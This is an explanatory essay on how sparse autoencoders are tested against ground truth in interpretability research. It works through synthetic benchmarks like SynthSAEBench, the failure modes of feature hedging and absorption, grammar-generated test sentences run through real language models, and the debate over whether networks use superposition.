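# Testing sparse autoencoders on natural data and on semi-synthetic data

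## What is being tested and what ground truth means

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers attach to a larger one to find out what the larger one represents. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers that individually have no obvious meaning. The SAE rewrites each list as a combination of a few units from a large set, and researchers hope that each unit will match something a person can name, such as the past tense or a positive tone. SAEs belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what happens inside trained networks. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies of SAEs in language processing alone.

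Testing an SAE is hard because nobody has a list of what a trained language model represents to check the SAE's units against. Researchers instead make up the activations themselves, feed controlled text to a real model, or use a large amount of ordinary text and accept that they know only part of the answer. How much each one can show depends on what counts as the right answer in that test.

### Activations and the autoencoder

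A language model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token.

An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes an activation *a* and returns a vector *z*, usually much longer, with one entry for each unit of the SAE; these units are called latents. The decoder turns *z* back into an approximation *â* of the original. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, give the standard form, which in slightly simpler notation is:

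z = σ(E(a − b) + c)

â = Dz + b

E and D are matrices, b and c are offsets, and training adjusts all four. The function σ sets most entries of z to zero. A common choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Each column of D is one latent's direction in activation space, so the reconstruction is a weighted sum of a few directions.

Training minimises a loss with two main parts:

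loss = ‖a − â‖² + λS(z)

The first part is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The second penalises codes with too many active entries. In the classic version, S(z) is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of z, and λ sets how much reconstruction accuracy the SAE gives up for sparsity. TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest entries. Nothing in the loss refers to concepts or true features. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore treat recovery of a specified structure as a separate endpoint from reconstruction and sparsity.

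In a small example, each activation has two numbers and is built from three features that point 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). This arrangement comes from *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026). Suppose an SAE has found exactly these directions, uses them in both encoder and decoder, and has no offsets. If only the first feature is active, at strength 2, the activation is (2, 0). The encoder multiplies it by each direction and gets 2, −1 and −1, the ReLU turns these into 2, 0 and 0, and the decoder returns (2, 0). The error is zero and, with λ at 0.1, the loss is 0.2.

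If the second feature is also active at strength 1, the activation becomes (1.5, 0.87). The encoder computes 1.5, 0 and −1.5, so only the first latent fires and the reconstruction is (1.5, 0). The squared error is 0.75 and the loss is 0.9. The SAE misses the second feature even though it has the right directions.

### Why the true features cannot simply be read off

The example assumes the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models store features as directions. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) split this hypothesis into two claims in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. Linear representation means that an activation is a weighted sum of fixed directions, where each weight is the value of one property of the text. Linear accessibility means that each property can be read from a weighted sum of the activation's entries. They point out that the design of SAEs relies on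 both.

Superposition is the further idea that a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions. A space of n dimensions has at most n mutually perpendicular directions, so if there are more than n features, some must overlap, and a reading of one is affected by others. This interference is tolerable as long as few features are active at once. For m features of which at most k are active, a width of order k log(m/k) suffices if any decoding method is allowed. Garg and colleagues prove that linear decoding requires a width that grows nearly with the square of k. In both cases the number of features can be exponential in the width, so a layer with a few hundred neurons could in principle represent a very large number of features.

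Inspecting single neurons is therefore not enough to identify the features. Shi and colleagues show that even two perpendicular features, if rotated 45 degrees away from the neuron axes, will make every neuron respond to both. Worse, different combinations of feature strengths can produce the same activation. In the three-feature example, strengths of 2, 1 and 0 produce the same activation as strengths of 3, 2 and 1, because equal amounts of the three directions cancel out. Choosing the first combination means assuming that the model uses few features at a time, which is reasonable but cannot be confirmed from the activation alone.

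The linear picture may also be incomplete. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports that there is still no consensus on how to formulate the linear representation hypothesis correctly, and describes directions that seem to encode a value, such as a cosine. Doubling a cosine gives a different and possibly impossible cosine, whereas under the strict linear reading it should mean that the same thing is more strongly present.

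### Four levels of ground truth

The word "feature" has two meanings in this literature. Garg and colleagues use it for a function of the text, such as whether the text is about dogs, which exists independently of any model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use it in their generator for a direction in activation space. It is safer to call the property of the text a concept and keep "feature" for the direction the model itself uses, because a test may have ground truth for only one of them.

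Ground truth is the correct answer against which a test compares an SAE. The most demanding kind is a list of feature directions, which researchers have when they generate the activations themselves. For example, the standard SynthSAEBench model contains 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, and anyone can compare them with an SAE's decoder. The generator also supplies feature firings, the record of which features were active on each sample. Directions and firings need separate tests because an SAE can get the directions right and the firings wrong, as in the example above. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), an audit of the field's metrics, has one score for each.

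With a real model, the available ground truth is usually a set of concept labels on the input. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) wrote a grammar that generates English sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject domain, then ran the sentences through two trained models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They therefore know these four properties of every sentence, but not the directions the models use to represent them.

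Unlabelled text has no ground truth. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) write in *SAEBench*, a suite of SAE tests, that the field came to measure and optimise sparsity as a stand-in because a model's internal features have no labels.

| Kind of test | Feature directions | Feature firings | Concept labels | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic activations | Known | Known | None, since there is no text | Vectors summed from randomly drawn directions |
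| Semi-synthetic evaluation | Unknown, though labels can help estimate them | Unknown | Known and controlled | Grammar-generated sentences run through a trained model |
| Naturalistic dataset, labelled | Unknown | Unknown | Known for a few concepts, not controlled | Biographies with labels for profession and gender |
| Naturalistic dataset, unlabelled | Unknown | Unknown | None | Ordinary web text |

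### What a label on the text leaves open

Mueller and colleagues generated the sentence "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings." Its labels are active voice, present tense, science and positive sentiment, and they are correct by construction. But the sentiment label doesn't show how Pythia-70M represents sentiment. The model might have a single direction for positive sentiment, separate ones for "brilliant" and "remarkable", or no such direction at the layer being tested. If an SAE scores badly on sentiment, the SAE may be at fault, or there may have been nothing for it to find.

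The usual check is to train a linear probe, a linear classifier that predicts the concept labels from the activations. If the probe succeeds on new inputs, the activations carry information about the concept in linear form. Mueller and colleagues also required each probe to perform at chance on every other concept, and report that their probes met both conditions. Shi and colleagues describe a study of chess-playing models that shows why the check is useful. Probes scored below 0.95 on F1 (a combined measure of precision and recall) for 6 of 15 strategy concepts, and SAEs did worst on those same concepts.

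Probes can mislead too. In the chess study, probes on a model with random weights still scored 0.89 on castling rights, because castling rights correlate with the move number and the form of the transcript. A probe can also score poorly on a concept that is present. Shi and colleagues give an example in which two features share one dimension, one pointing up and the other down. If each is active one time in a hundred, a ReLU decoder recovers about 99 percent of the variance of each, while the best linear decoder recovers at most half. Even a good probe score does not prove that the model uses the concept. To test that, researchers have to intervene, for example by steering, which means changing a latent or a direction inside the model and observing what changes downstream.

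A list of labels also fixes a level of description, and the choice can be arbitrary. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) give the example of an electrical circuit with four measurable quantities: temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Physical laws relate them so that only two can vary freely. A method that recovers only temperature and current has therefore lost no information, even though it has found just two of the four listed quantities. They argue that existing metrics cannot distinguish this harmless omission from a real loss.

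### The basic measurements

Two standard measurements in SAE papers need no ground truth. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces, calculated as one minus the ratio of the mean squared reconstruction error to the total variance. L0 measures sparsity as the average number of latents active on one input.

To measure recovery, many papers report a "mean correlation coefficient", or MCC. Unfortunately the name refers to at least two different quantities.

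Direction MCC measures how closely an SAE's decoder directions match known feature directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compute the absolute cosine similarity between every decoder direction and every true feature (1 for parallel, 0 for perpendicular), find the best one-to-one pairing, and average over the pairs. Despite its name, the metric doesn't use correlation. There are only as many pairs as there are directions in the smaller set, so an SAE with 4,096 latents could score a perfect 1.0 against 16,384 features while leaving three quarters of them unmatched.

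Label MCC compares the activity of latents with concept labels and does not use the decoder. For each concept, Mueller and colleagues find the latent whose activity correlates best with the label across inputs, then average these correlations over the concepts. A concept with several values, such as sentiment, is first split into yes-or-no labels. Joshi and colleagues describe another variant of MCC that also uses correlations but requires one-to-one matching, and they show that it can be badly inflated when the concepts are correlated.

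The difference matters because the two scores can rank SAEs in opposite orders. The earlier example of three features in the plane can show this with four inputs: each feature alone at strength 2, and a mix of the first at 2 and the second at 1. Each feature's on-off pattern serves as its label. One SAE has three latents pointing in the true directions. Another has four latents pointing right, left, up and down, which can reconstruct any point in the plane but match only one of the true features exactly.

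| SAE | Explained variance | L0 | Direction MCC | Label MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True directions | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Axis directions | 1.00 | 1.75 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

The rival SAE has the higher label MCC because its "up" latent responds to the mixed input, while the first SAE drops the second feature altogether. With λ at 0.1, the rival also has the lower training loss, 0.25 against 0.38. Four hand-picked inputs are no evidence about real SAEs, and in two dimensions even a wrong direction lies close to a right one. Still, the example shows that an "MCC of 0.9" cannot be interpreted without knowing which MCC it is.

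### The trade-off between control and realism

*SAGE* (Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) describes a trade-off in relying only on tests where everything is known. Toy models and similar proxies have predefined features, but this limits how far the results generalise. Realistic tasks can also supply a reference, but only if researchers already know the circuit, meaning the part of the model's computation that performs the task. Few circuits are known that well, which limits the range of models and tasks that can be tested. The standard case is a single task in GPT-2 Small, where the model must work out which of two people in a sentence is the indirect object. *SAGE* aims to widen this range by automatically locating the relevant parts of a model and estimating feature directions from labels.

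Chanin and Garriga-Alonso accept the first limit openly. Their generator assumes linear directions, simplifies the dependencies between features, and may omit phenomena that nobody has thought to model. They defend it as a lower-bound test: an SAE that fails when the linear representation hypothesis holds by construction has little hope on a real language model. On this argument a failure is informative and a success much less so. I think — 

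and their own list of limitations points the same way — that the argument also needs a generator no harder than a real model in other respects. Nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they correlate, so nobody can yet check that condition.

Semi-synthetic evaluation gives up known directions to use a real model, but the real models used so far have mostly been small. Venhoff and colleagues used Pythia-70M, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B, and Mueller and colleagues used Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Gemma-2-2B, the largest of the three, has between two and three billion parameters, and results on it may not hold for much larger models.

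## Synthetic activations with known features

The most direct way to get ground truth is to generate synthetic activations. A researcher chooses a set of directions, switches a few of them on at random for each sample, adds them up, and trains an SAE on the sums. The SAE isn't trained to match the chosen directions, so if its decoder matches them, the method has recovered the true features.

### The first toy result

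In 2022 Lee Sharkey and colleagues at Conjecture, an AI safety company, tried this with a one-layer autoencoder and the classic L1 sparsity penalty. They drew twice as many feature directions as the space had dimensions, made some features more common than others, and made certain features fire together more often than chance. Their score was the cosine similarity between each true feature and the closest latent's direction, averaged over the features. Unlike direction MCC, this score can match one latent to several features.

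The autoencoder recovered the planted directions almost completely. This surprised the team, who had thought it might learn directions that reconstruct the data well but don't match the planted ones. That does happen when the L1 penalty is too weak, giving low reconstruction error but poor recovery. Recovery was good for penalty coefficients between roughly 0.03 and 0.3. The number of latents didn't have to equal the number of features, as long as it wasn't lower. Recovery stayed high and declined only slowly as the number of latents rose from one to eight times the number of features.

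The same team then trained autoencoders on a small language model, and the results looked different enough from those on the toy data that the team called for more experiments before drawing conclusions. Later work also used synthetic data, but without a common setup. According to Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, most studies of SAE designs include a synthetic experiment, but often with fewer than ten independent features or a generator built for one paper, so nobody can compare the results. They intended SynthSAEBench to be a standard benchmark for these experiments.

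### How SynthSAEBench builds an activation

The generator starts by deciding which of its 16,384 features fire. Each feature has its own firing probability, and these follow a Zipfian distribution, in which a few features are common and most are rare, as with words in a language. To make firings correlated, the generator uses a Gaussian copula. It draws one normally distributed number gᵢ for each feature, with correlations between the numbers, and the feature fires if its number clears a threshold:

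feature i fires if gᵢ > Φ⁻¹(1 − pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the feature's firing probability and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. A feature with a firing probability of 5 percent fires when its number exceeds about 1.64. The threshold sets how often each feature fires, and the correlations between the numbers determine which features tend to fire together.

These correlations are weak at the standard settings. The formula for the correlation matrix implies a typical correlation of about 0.05, positive or negative, between the numbers behind two features. The trees create much stronger dependence. Each of the 128 trees has a root, four children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren, so together they contain 10,880 of the features. A child can fire only if its parent does, and at most one child of the same parent can fire at a time. In the paper's example,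 a golden retriever is a dog and a dog is an animal, but nothing is both a dog and a bird. The generator raises the children's initial probabilities to make up for the firings that these rules remove.

Every active feature then receives a strength, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean between 4 and 5 and with negative values set to zero. A child's strength also rises and falls with its parent's. The activation is the sum of the active directions, each multiplied by its strength, plus a small constant offset:

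a = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + b

The activations have 768 dimensions, so there are about 21 features per dimension, compared with two in the 2022 experiment. The feature directions start out random, and a short optimisation pushes them apart. On average, 34 features are active at once. The activations have a mean length of 28, chosen to match layer 10 of Pythia-160M, a small open language model.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend SAEs with 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because they expect any SAE on a language model to have fewer latents than the model has features. Training one on 200 million samples takes 15 to 20 minutes on a single high-end GPU. This is fast enough to repeat runs, so they trained five copies of each SAE at each sparsity level. For most designs, the variation between copies was too small to see on their plots. On SAEBench, which uses real language models,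 they found that results varied so much between runs that small differences between designs are hard to judge.

### Which designs recover the features

The benchmark compares five designs, which differ mainly in how they select active latents. The standard L1 SAE uses the penalty from the 2022 experiment. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent and sets any value below it to zero. BatchTopK keeps the largest values across a batch of samples, so one sample can use more latents than another.

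A Matryoshka SAE is a BatchTopK SAE with a different loss. It arranges its latents in nested groups, here the first 128, the first 512, the first 2,048 and all 4,096. Each group has to reconstruct the activation using only its own latents, and the loss is the sum of the four groups' errors. Matching Pursuit has no encoder. It finds the latent whose direction best fits the activation, subtracts the activation's component along that direction, and repeats this on the remainder a fixed number of times.

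| Design | Explained variance | Direction MCC and F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | Poor | Best, with F1 peaking at about 0.88 |
| BatchTopK | Between the extremes | Between the extremes |
| JumpReLU | Close to BatchTopK | Close to BatchTopK |
| Matching Pursuit | Best | Poor |
| Standard L1 | Poor in a test with deeper trees | Poor in a test with deeper trees |

F1 here measures how well each latent detects the feature closest to its direction. Precision is the share of the latent's firings in which the feature also fires, and recall is the share of the feature's firings in which the latent also fires. Letting more latents fire raised recall and lowered precision in every design.

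So the two designs at the extremes swap places when ranked by recovery instead of reconstruction. The Matching Pursuit result is more instructive because this design has the more powerful method for choosing latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the features fixed. Fewer dimensions mean more overlap between directions. As overlap grew, explained variance fell for the other designs but rose for Matching Pursuit, even though Matching Pursuit's direction MCC and F1 fell.

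This probably happens because each step of the procedure subtracts a projection, which always reduces the remaining error, whether or not the chosen latent corresponds to an active feature. With 4,096 randomly placed directions in 768 dimensions, the closest one to an arbitrary remainder has a cosine similarity of about 0.13 and removes nearly 2 percent of its squared length. In 256 dimensions, the same step removes about 5 percent. When the space is more crowded, closer fits occur by chance, and a method that searches for the best fit at every step will select them. This improves the reconstruction but makes the list of active latents less accurate.

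Supervised linear probes trained to detect the 4,096 most common features did much better than any SAE. Their mean F1 was 0.974, so the information was present in linear form and the SAEs missed some of it. But each probe's firing threshold was tuned on held-out samples to maximise its F1, whereas a latent counted as firing whenever its value exceeded zero. Better thresholds for the latents might close part of the gap. On the other hand, the SAE's F1, like its direction MCC, ignores the many features that have no latent.

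### Hedging

A small example shows why narrow SAEs can learn wrong directions. Suppose feature A is always active at strength 1, and feature B is active half the time, at the same strength and at right angles to A. The activations are then (1, 0) and (1, 1), equally often. The SAE has a single latent and, for simplicity, no offsets.

One might expect the latent to point along A, since A is always there. It would then reconstruct (1, 0) perfectly and miss B entirely in (1, 1), for a squared error of 1 half the time and 0.5 on average. But tilting the latent towards B does better. The best direction is the leading eigenvector of the matrix of average products of the coordinates:

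| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 |

That eigenvector is (0.85, 0.53). The tilted latent makes an error of 0.28 on A alone and 0.11 on the pair, so its average error is 0.19, less than half that of the correct direction. Only one latent fires in either case, so measuring sparsity wouldn't reveal the problem.

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) named this effect in *Feature Hedging*. It occurs only when there are too few latents and features fire together, and it worsens as either the shortage or the correlation grows. If B fires in a share q of the cases where A fires, the latent tilts by an angle θ, where tan 2θ = 2q/(1 − q). The tilt is 6 degrees at q = 0.1 and 32 degrees at q = 0.5. SynthSAEBench shows the expected pattern on a larger scale. With stronger correlations between features, explained variance rose for every design except Matryoshka, and F1 fell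 slightly. The paper attributes the Matryoshka exception to latents that had stopped firing.

A is unknown in a language model, so *Feature Hedging* tests for the tilt indirectly. It adds new latents to a trained SAE, continues training, and checks how the old latents' directions change. If an old latent contained a component of a missing feature, it should lose that component once a new latent represents the feature. The old latents did change in this way, which supports the mechanism, but the test cannot measure how far the SAE was from the model's own features at the start.

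### Absorption

An SAE can learn the wrong directions even when it has enough latents for every feature. With a second latent, the SAE in the example could learn A and B exactly, using one latent for (1, 0) and two for (1, 1), for an average L0 of 1.5. But it could also learn A and the combined direction (0.71, 0.71), using the first latent only when A appears alone and the second for the pair. This solution also reconstructs the data perfectly, and its average L0 is only 1. With the L1 penalty and λ at 0.1, its loss is 0.12, compared with 0.15 for the correct solution.

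This is absorption. For example, A could be "animal" and B could be "dog". The animal latent points in exactly the right direction and looks sensible on every input where it fires, but it doesn't fire on dogs, because the dog latent represents the animal part of the activation instead.

| SAE | Mean squared error | L0 | Direction MCC | Share of A's firings caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One latent, along A | 0.50 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
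| One latent, hedged | 0.19 | 1.0 | 0.85 | 1.0 |
| Two latents, correct | 0.00 | 1.5 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Two latents, absorbed | 0.00 | 1.0 | 0.85 | 0.5 |

In both pairs, the wrong solution has the lower loss. The reconstruction term causes hedging, and the sparsity term causes absorption. Direction MCC is 0.85 in both wrong solutions, so a test based only on directions couldn't distinguish them, even though the hedged latent fires every time A does and the absorbed latent misses half of A's firings.

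In *A Is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2025) looked for absorption in real models, using the first letter of a token as the concept. A token's first letter is unambiguous, and a linear probe can supply a direction for comparison. In an SAE trained on Gemma-2-2B, a latent that otherwise detected tokens beginning with S failed to fire on "short". A latent specific to that word fired instead and contributed the S direction. The true feature is unknown here too, but the labels show where the general latent fails to fire.

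The example also helps explain why Matryoshka SAEs do well on SynthSAEBench. Suppose the first nested group contains only the animal latent. If the dog latent absorbs its role, that group can't reconstruct (1, 1), and its average error rises to 1. The nested loss therefore penalizes absorption. But the same group is an SAE with one latent for two correlated features, which is the situation that produces hedging. At least in this example, nesting replaces absorption with a milder form of hedging. That exchange should improve results on SynthSAEBench, because trees cover two thirds of its features.

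### Does failure here imply failure on a real model?

In addition to their lower-bound argument, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso claim that the results indicate the bottleneck is the design and training of SAEs, not the linear representation hypothesis.

This claim goes too far, because the results show only that SAEs can fail even when the hypothesis holds. They don't show whether the hypothesis is false in language models and causes further errors there. A narrow SAE could hedge between linear features and also mishandle non-linear ones.

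The lower-bound argument holds only if the synthetic data are no harder than real activations, and they may be harder in at least one respect. The average feature in SynthSAEBench has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbour. SynthSAEBench estimates that a billion features would overlap about as much in a model as wide as Gemma-2-2B. But overlap depends mostly on width and only weakly on the number of features, and SynthSAEBench calculates that the average would be below 0.1 in 6,000 dimensions, even with ten trillion features. An SAE that struggles with interference at 0.15 might therefore do better in a large model, where features overlap less.

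The placement of the directions also matters. The generator separates all pairs of features in the same way, regardless of which ones fire together. A trained network could put features that often occur together at right angles and let features that never occur together overlap, which would cause less interference for the same amount of crowding. Tests with random directions cannot show whether networks do this well enough to help an SAE.

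The SAEs also differed in width. Conjecture's autoencoder had at least as many latents as there were features when it recovered nearly all of them, while every SAE in SynthSAEBench has a quarter as many latents as features. This probably explains much of the difference between the two verdicts, and SynthSAEBench openly treats clean recovery by a narrow SAE as the problem to be solved. The ratio in a real model is unknown, however, so we don't know how much a lack of width limits recovery there.

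One argument for the benchmark is that it reproduces five findings from language models, including that Matryoshka SAEs recover features well but reconstruct activations poorly, that Matching Pursuit SAEs do the reverse, and that supervised probes do better than SAEs. This is decent evidence that the generator captures something relevant, though it would be better evidence if the generator had predicted a finding before anyone saw it in a language model. The ranking is also not completely stable. When features varied a great deal in strength, the standard L1 SAE, otherwise among the weakest, achieved the highest direction MCC of all. The paper has no explanation for this result, and nobody knows how much feature strengths vary in a real model.

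The reasoning behind hedging and absorption does carry over, because it doesn't depend on 768 dimensions or on any particular level of crowding. The wrong solution can have a lower loss than the right one whenever an SAE has too few latents for features that fire together, or when it has a sparsity term and the features form a hierarchy. A score of 0.88 describes only one generator, which is useful for comparing designs and for checking the metrics themselves, as in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*

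### What the generator leaves out

Every feature in SynthSAEBench is a straight line from the origin, but real networks may not represent quantities this way. *The world inside neural networks*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, gives the example of a network that tracks the position of a car on a hill. Moving the activation in a straight line from one position to another garbles the output along the way, or lands on a different valid activation so that the car appears to jump. The positions seem to lie along a curve. A latent that points in one direction can match only parts of such a curve, so an SAE might need many latents to represent a single quantity. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso list curved features as future work and note that scoring an SAE on them is difficult, because a curved feature has no single correct direction to compare with.

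The synthetic activations are also unusually even in size, with a standard deviation of 5 around their mean length of 28. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, produce massive activations, a handful of entries that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest, often on the first token of a text. These outliers can badly distort a test. If one activation in a thousand is a hundred times as long as the others, it accounts for about 91 percent of the total squared length. An SAE could reproduce that one activation, return nothing useful for the other 999, and still have an explained variance of about 0.9. Researchers can avoid the problem by removing such tokens before training, but they have to notice them first, and a benchmark without outliers gives them no practice in doing so.

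Finally, synthetic activations are not passed to later layers and do not produce text. Researchers can test whether a latent matches a feature, but they cannot use steering to test whether changing the latent would change a model's behaviour.

### Was superposition a mistake?

A more basic objection is that real networks may have little superposition, which SynthSAEBench builds in as thousands of randomly placed, overlapping directions. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published on 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argues that researchers, himself included, misread the original evidence for superposition. He claims that networks mostly do not pack unrelated concepts together, and that their neurons are legible units. If he is right, SAEs have much less to untangle and may be solving the wrong problem.

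Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image model from 2014, that fired for cat faces and for the fronts of cars. Researchers had long treated it as proof of polysemanticity, meaning that one neuron can do several unrelated jobs. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V-shaped contour. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and that rounded shapes lower its activation. When a neuron does respond to different things, he attributes this to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which the neuron comes to detect related things during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

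Cammarata's training experiments are more persuasive than reinterpretations of old examples, which are easy to make after the fact. He retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary architectural improvements and reports that 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret, where previously almost none had been. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the small versions covered broader concepts, such as cars in general, where a larger network distinguished many kinds of car. This is evidence against the idea that networks combine unrelated concepts in the same neuron when they run out of neurons, because the small versions should then have done this the most.

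The evidence from language models is more preliminary. In an audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata looked at neuron poles, the positive and negative sides of each neuron taken separately. He estimates that about 90 percent have one main job, 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. He warns that these numbers depend on how many weak activations one counts and what one accepts as a single job. *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that his 2023 project could interpret 1.7 percent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, and that he now finds a single main meaning for about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 from the same model. The tools and criteria also changed, and Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, rightly objects to treating the rise from 1.7 to 90 percent as a like-for-like improvement.

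IBTimes UK quotes Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, as calling the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and he still finds several of its examples polysemantic. The central difficulty is that an ingenious person can find a common thread in almost any set of inputs, so a description is of little use until it predicts something new.

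Goodfire's technical follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), partly answers this objection. The researchers had AI agents write descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then tested what the descriptions could predict. Given only a description, a judge model could tell passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95 percent accuracy. Random text is a fairly easy comparison, because most of it is unrelated to the neuron's topic. In a harder test, the researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong firings with ones simulated from the description, which repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage. They also concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

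Their other main result is that setting the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9 percent. That figure comes from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a short pseudonymous study, applied the same 2.9 percent limit to 23 open models. The share of neurons a model needs falls with size, from 37.9 percent in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed for each token rises about twentyfold. Explaining a single prediction neuron by neuron therefore means explaining more neurons in the larger model. Nanda raises a related worry in the Hindustan Times, that neurons which are harmless and easy to understand individually could still do something dangerous in combination.

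*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), written in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, examined what neurons contribute to the output as well as what makes them fire. In about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron can still fire for unrelated facts while making the same contribution to the output each time. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper.

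For synthetic tests, it matters a lot whether these findings about neurons are evidence about superposition elsewhere in the model. Polysemanticity and superposition are easy to confuse. *Superposition Is Not Just Neuron Polysemanticity* quotes a glossary by Nanda on the difference: a layer with more features than neurons must have polysemantic neurons, but polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition, as in the rotated pair of features that Shi and colleagues describe. Showing that the cat-and-car neuron has a single function therefore removes one example of polysemanticity, but ruling out superposition in a layer would require showing that every neuron in it responds to only one feature, even at the weak activations that the audits largely set aside.

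Cammarata's evidence is a stronger objection to random, overlapping features as a model of a network's neurons than as a model of its residual stream, the running vector that each layer of a language model reads and adds to. The residual stream is a common place to train SAEs. In GPT-2 XL it has 1,600 dimensions, and the model's 307,200 neurons each write to it in their own direction. By the last layer, that makes 192 directions per dimension, compared with 21 in SynthSAEBench, so they cannot all be perpendicular, even if every neuron has a clear function. Cammarata's evidence might help researchers test SAEs on the residual stream, because neurons with well-tested descriptions would provide candidate directions from a trained network to compare with an SAE's decoder.

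## Controlled text run through real language models

Steering requires a trained model whose later layers can respond to the change, which a semi-synthetic evaluation provides. Mueller and colleagues used their generated sentences to test whether SAEs separate four concepts, and whether changing one inside the model affects the other three.

### The sentences and the SAEs

Their generator is a probabilistic context-free grammar, a set of rules for expanding a sentence template into phrases and then words by choosing at random among the options. It first picks a value for each of four concepts, then draws words that fit. Voice is active or passive; tense is past or present; sentiment is positive, neutral or negative; and domain is news, science, fantasy or other. One active, past-tense, negative fantasy sentence is "Unsuccessfully, the malevolent dragon damaged the corrupted land." The training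 set has 382,459 sentences and the test set has 1,007.

By default, the four concepts vary independently. To make the task harder, Mueller and colleagues added more training sentences that combined positive sentiment with science, raising the correlation between the two in steps from 0 to 1. The two concepts stayed uncorrelated in the test sentences. An SAE that merged "positive" and "science" into one latent could seem to work on the training data, but that latent would match neither label well on the test data.

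The experiments used SAEs of four designs, trained on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B without changing the models. The designs were ReLU; TopK; SpADE, which makes weaker assumptions about how concepts are arranged in activation space; and the sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE), which learns from differences between pairs of activations. The SSAEs used each model's final layer and the others used its middle layer, which makes SSAEs harder to compare with the other designs, although pilot runs suggested that the others would have done worse on the final layer. The baselines were linear probes, single neurons, SAEs with random weights, and public SAEs that other groups had trained on large collections of natural text.

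Some of the SAEs trained on the grammar's sentences were not sparse. In the ReLU versions, 41 to 50 percent of the latents were active on a typical input, compared with less than half a percent in the public SAEs. The TopK versions allowed only 128 active latents, but on Gemma-2-2B they explained 73 to 78 percent of the variance, while the public SAE explained 94 percent. A poor result for one of these SAEs may therefore be due to its training rather than a limitation of SAEs in general.

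### How well the latents matched the labels

The first measure was label MCC, for which Mueller and colleagues chose latents on the training sentences and computed correlations on the test sentences. Probes scored far higher than every SAE until the correlation between positive sentiment and science reached 0.9, after which their scores fell sharply. SpADE's scores held steady up to a correlation of 0.5. SSAEs' scores held steady up to 1, as the theory behind them predicts, and were at or near the top among the SAEs. TopK also did well.

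The public SAEs scored about as well as the best SAEs trained on the generated sentences. Mueller and colleagues had expected them to do worse, because the grammar varies only a few things, which an SAE trained on its output should isolate more easily. In a second experiment that linked past tense to passive voice, the public SAEs were far better at finding the past tense, especially in Gemma-2-2B. These results suggest that an existing SAE trained on a large general corpus can replace one trained on text written around the concepts of interest. But they don't isolate the effect of the training text, because the public SAEs also differed in sparsity and amount of training data.

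### Four scores for disentanglement

Label MCC was well below 1 for the SAEs, but this metric can't show why. A latent might respond to several concepts, a concept might be spread over several latents, or the SAE might have lost the information. To tell these apart, Mueller and colleagues used four scores from DCI-ES, a set that comes from research on learning the hidden causes behind data. The four scores were disentanglement, completeness, informativeness and explicitness.

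The first two start from a table of importances. A classifier learns to predict each concept from all the latents, and Rᵢⱼ records how much latent i contributes to predicting concept j. The entries for each concept add up to 1. For disentanglement, each latent's row is rescaled in the same way, so that pᵢⱼ is the share of latent i's importance that goes to concept j:

disentanglement of latent i: Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log pᵢⱼ

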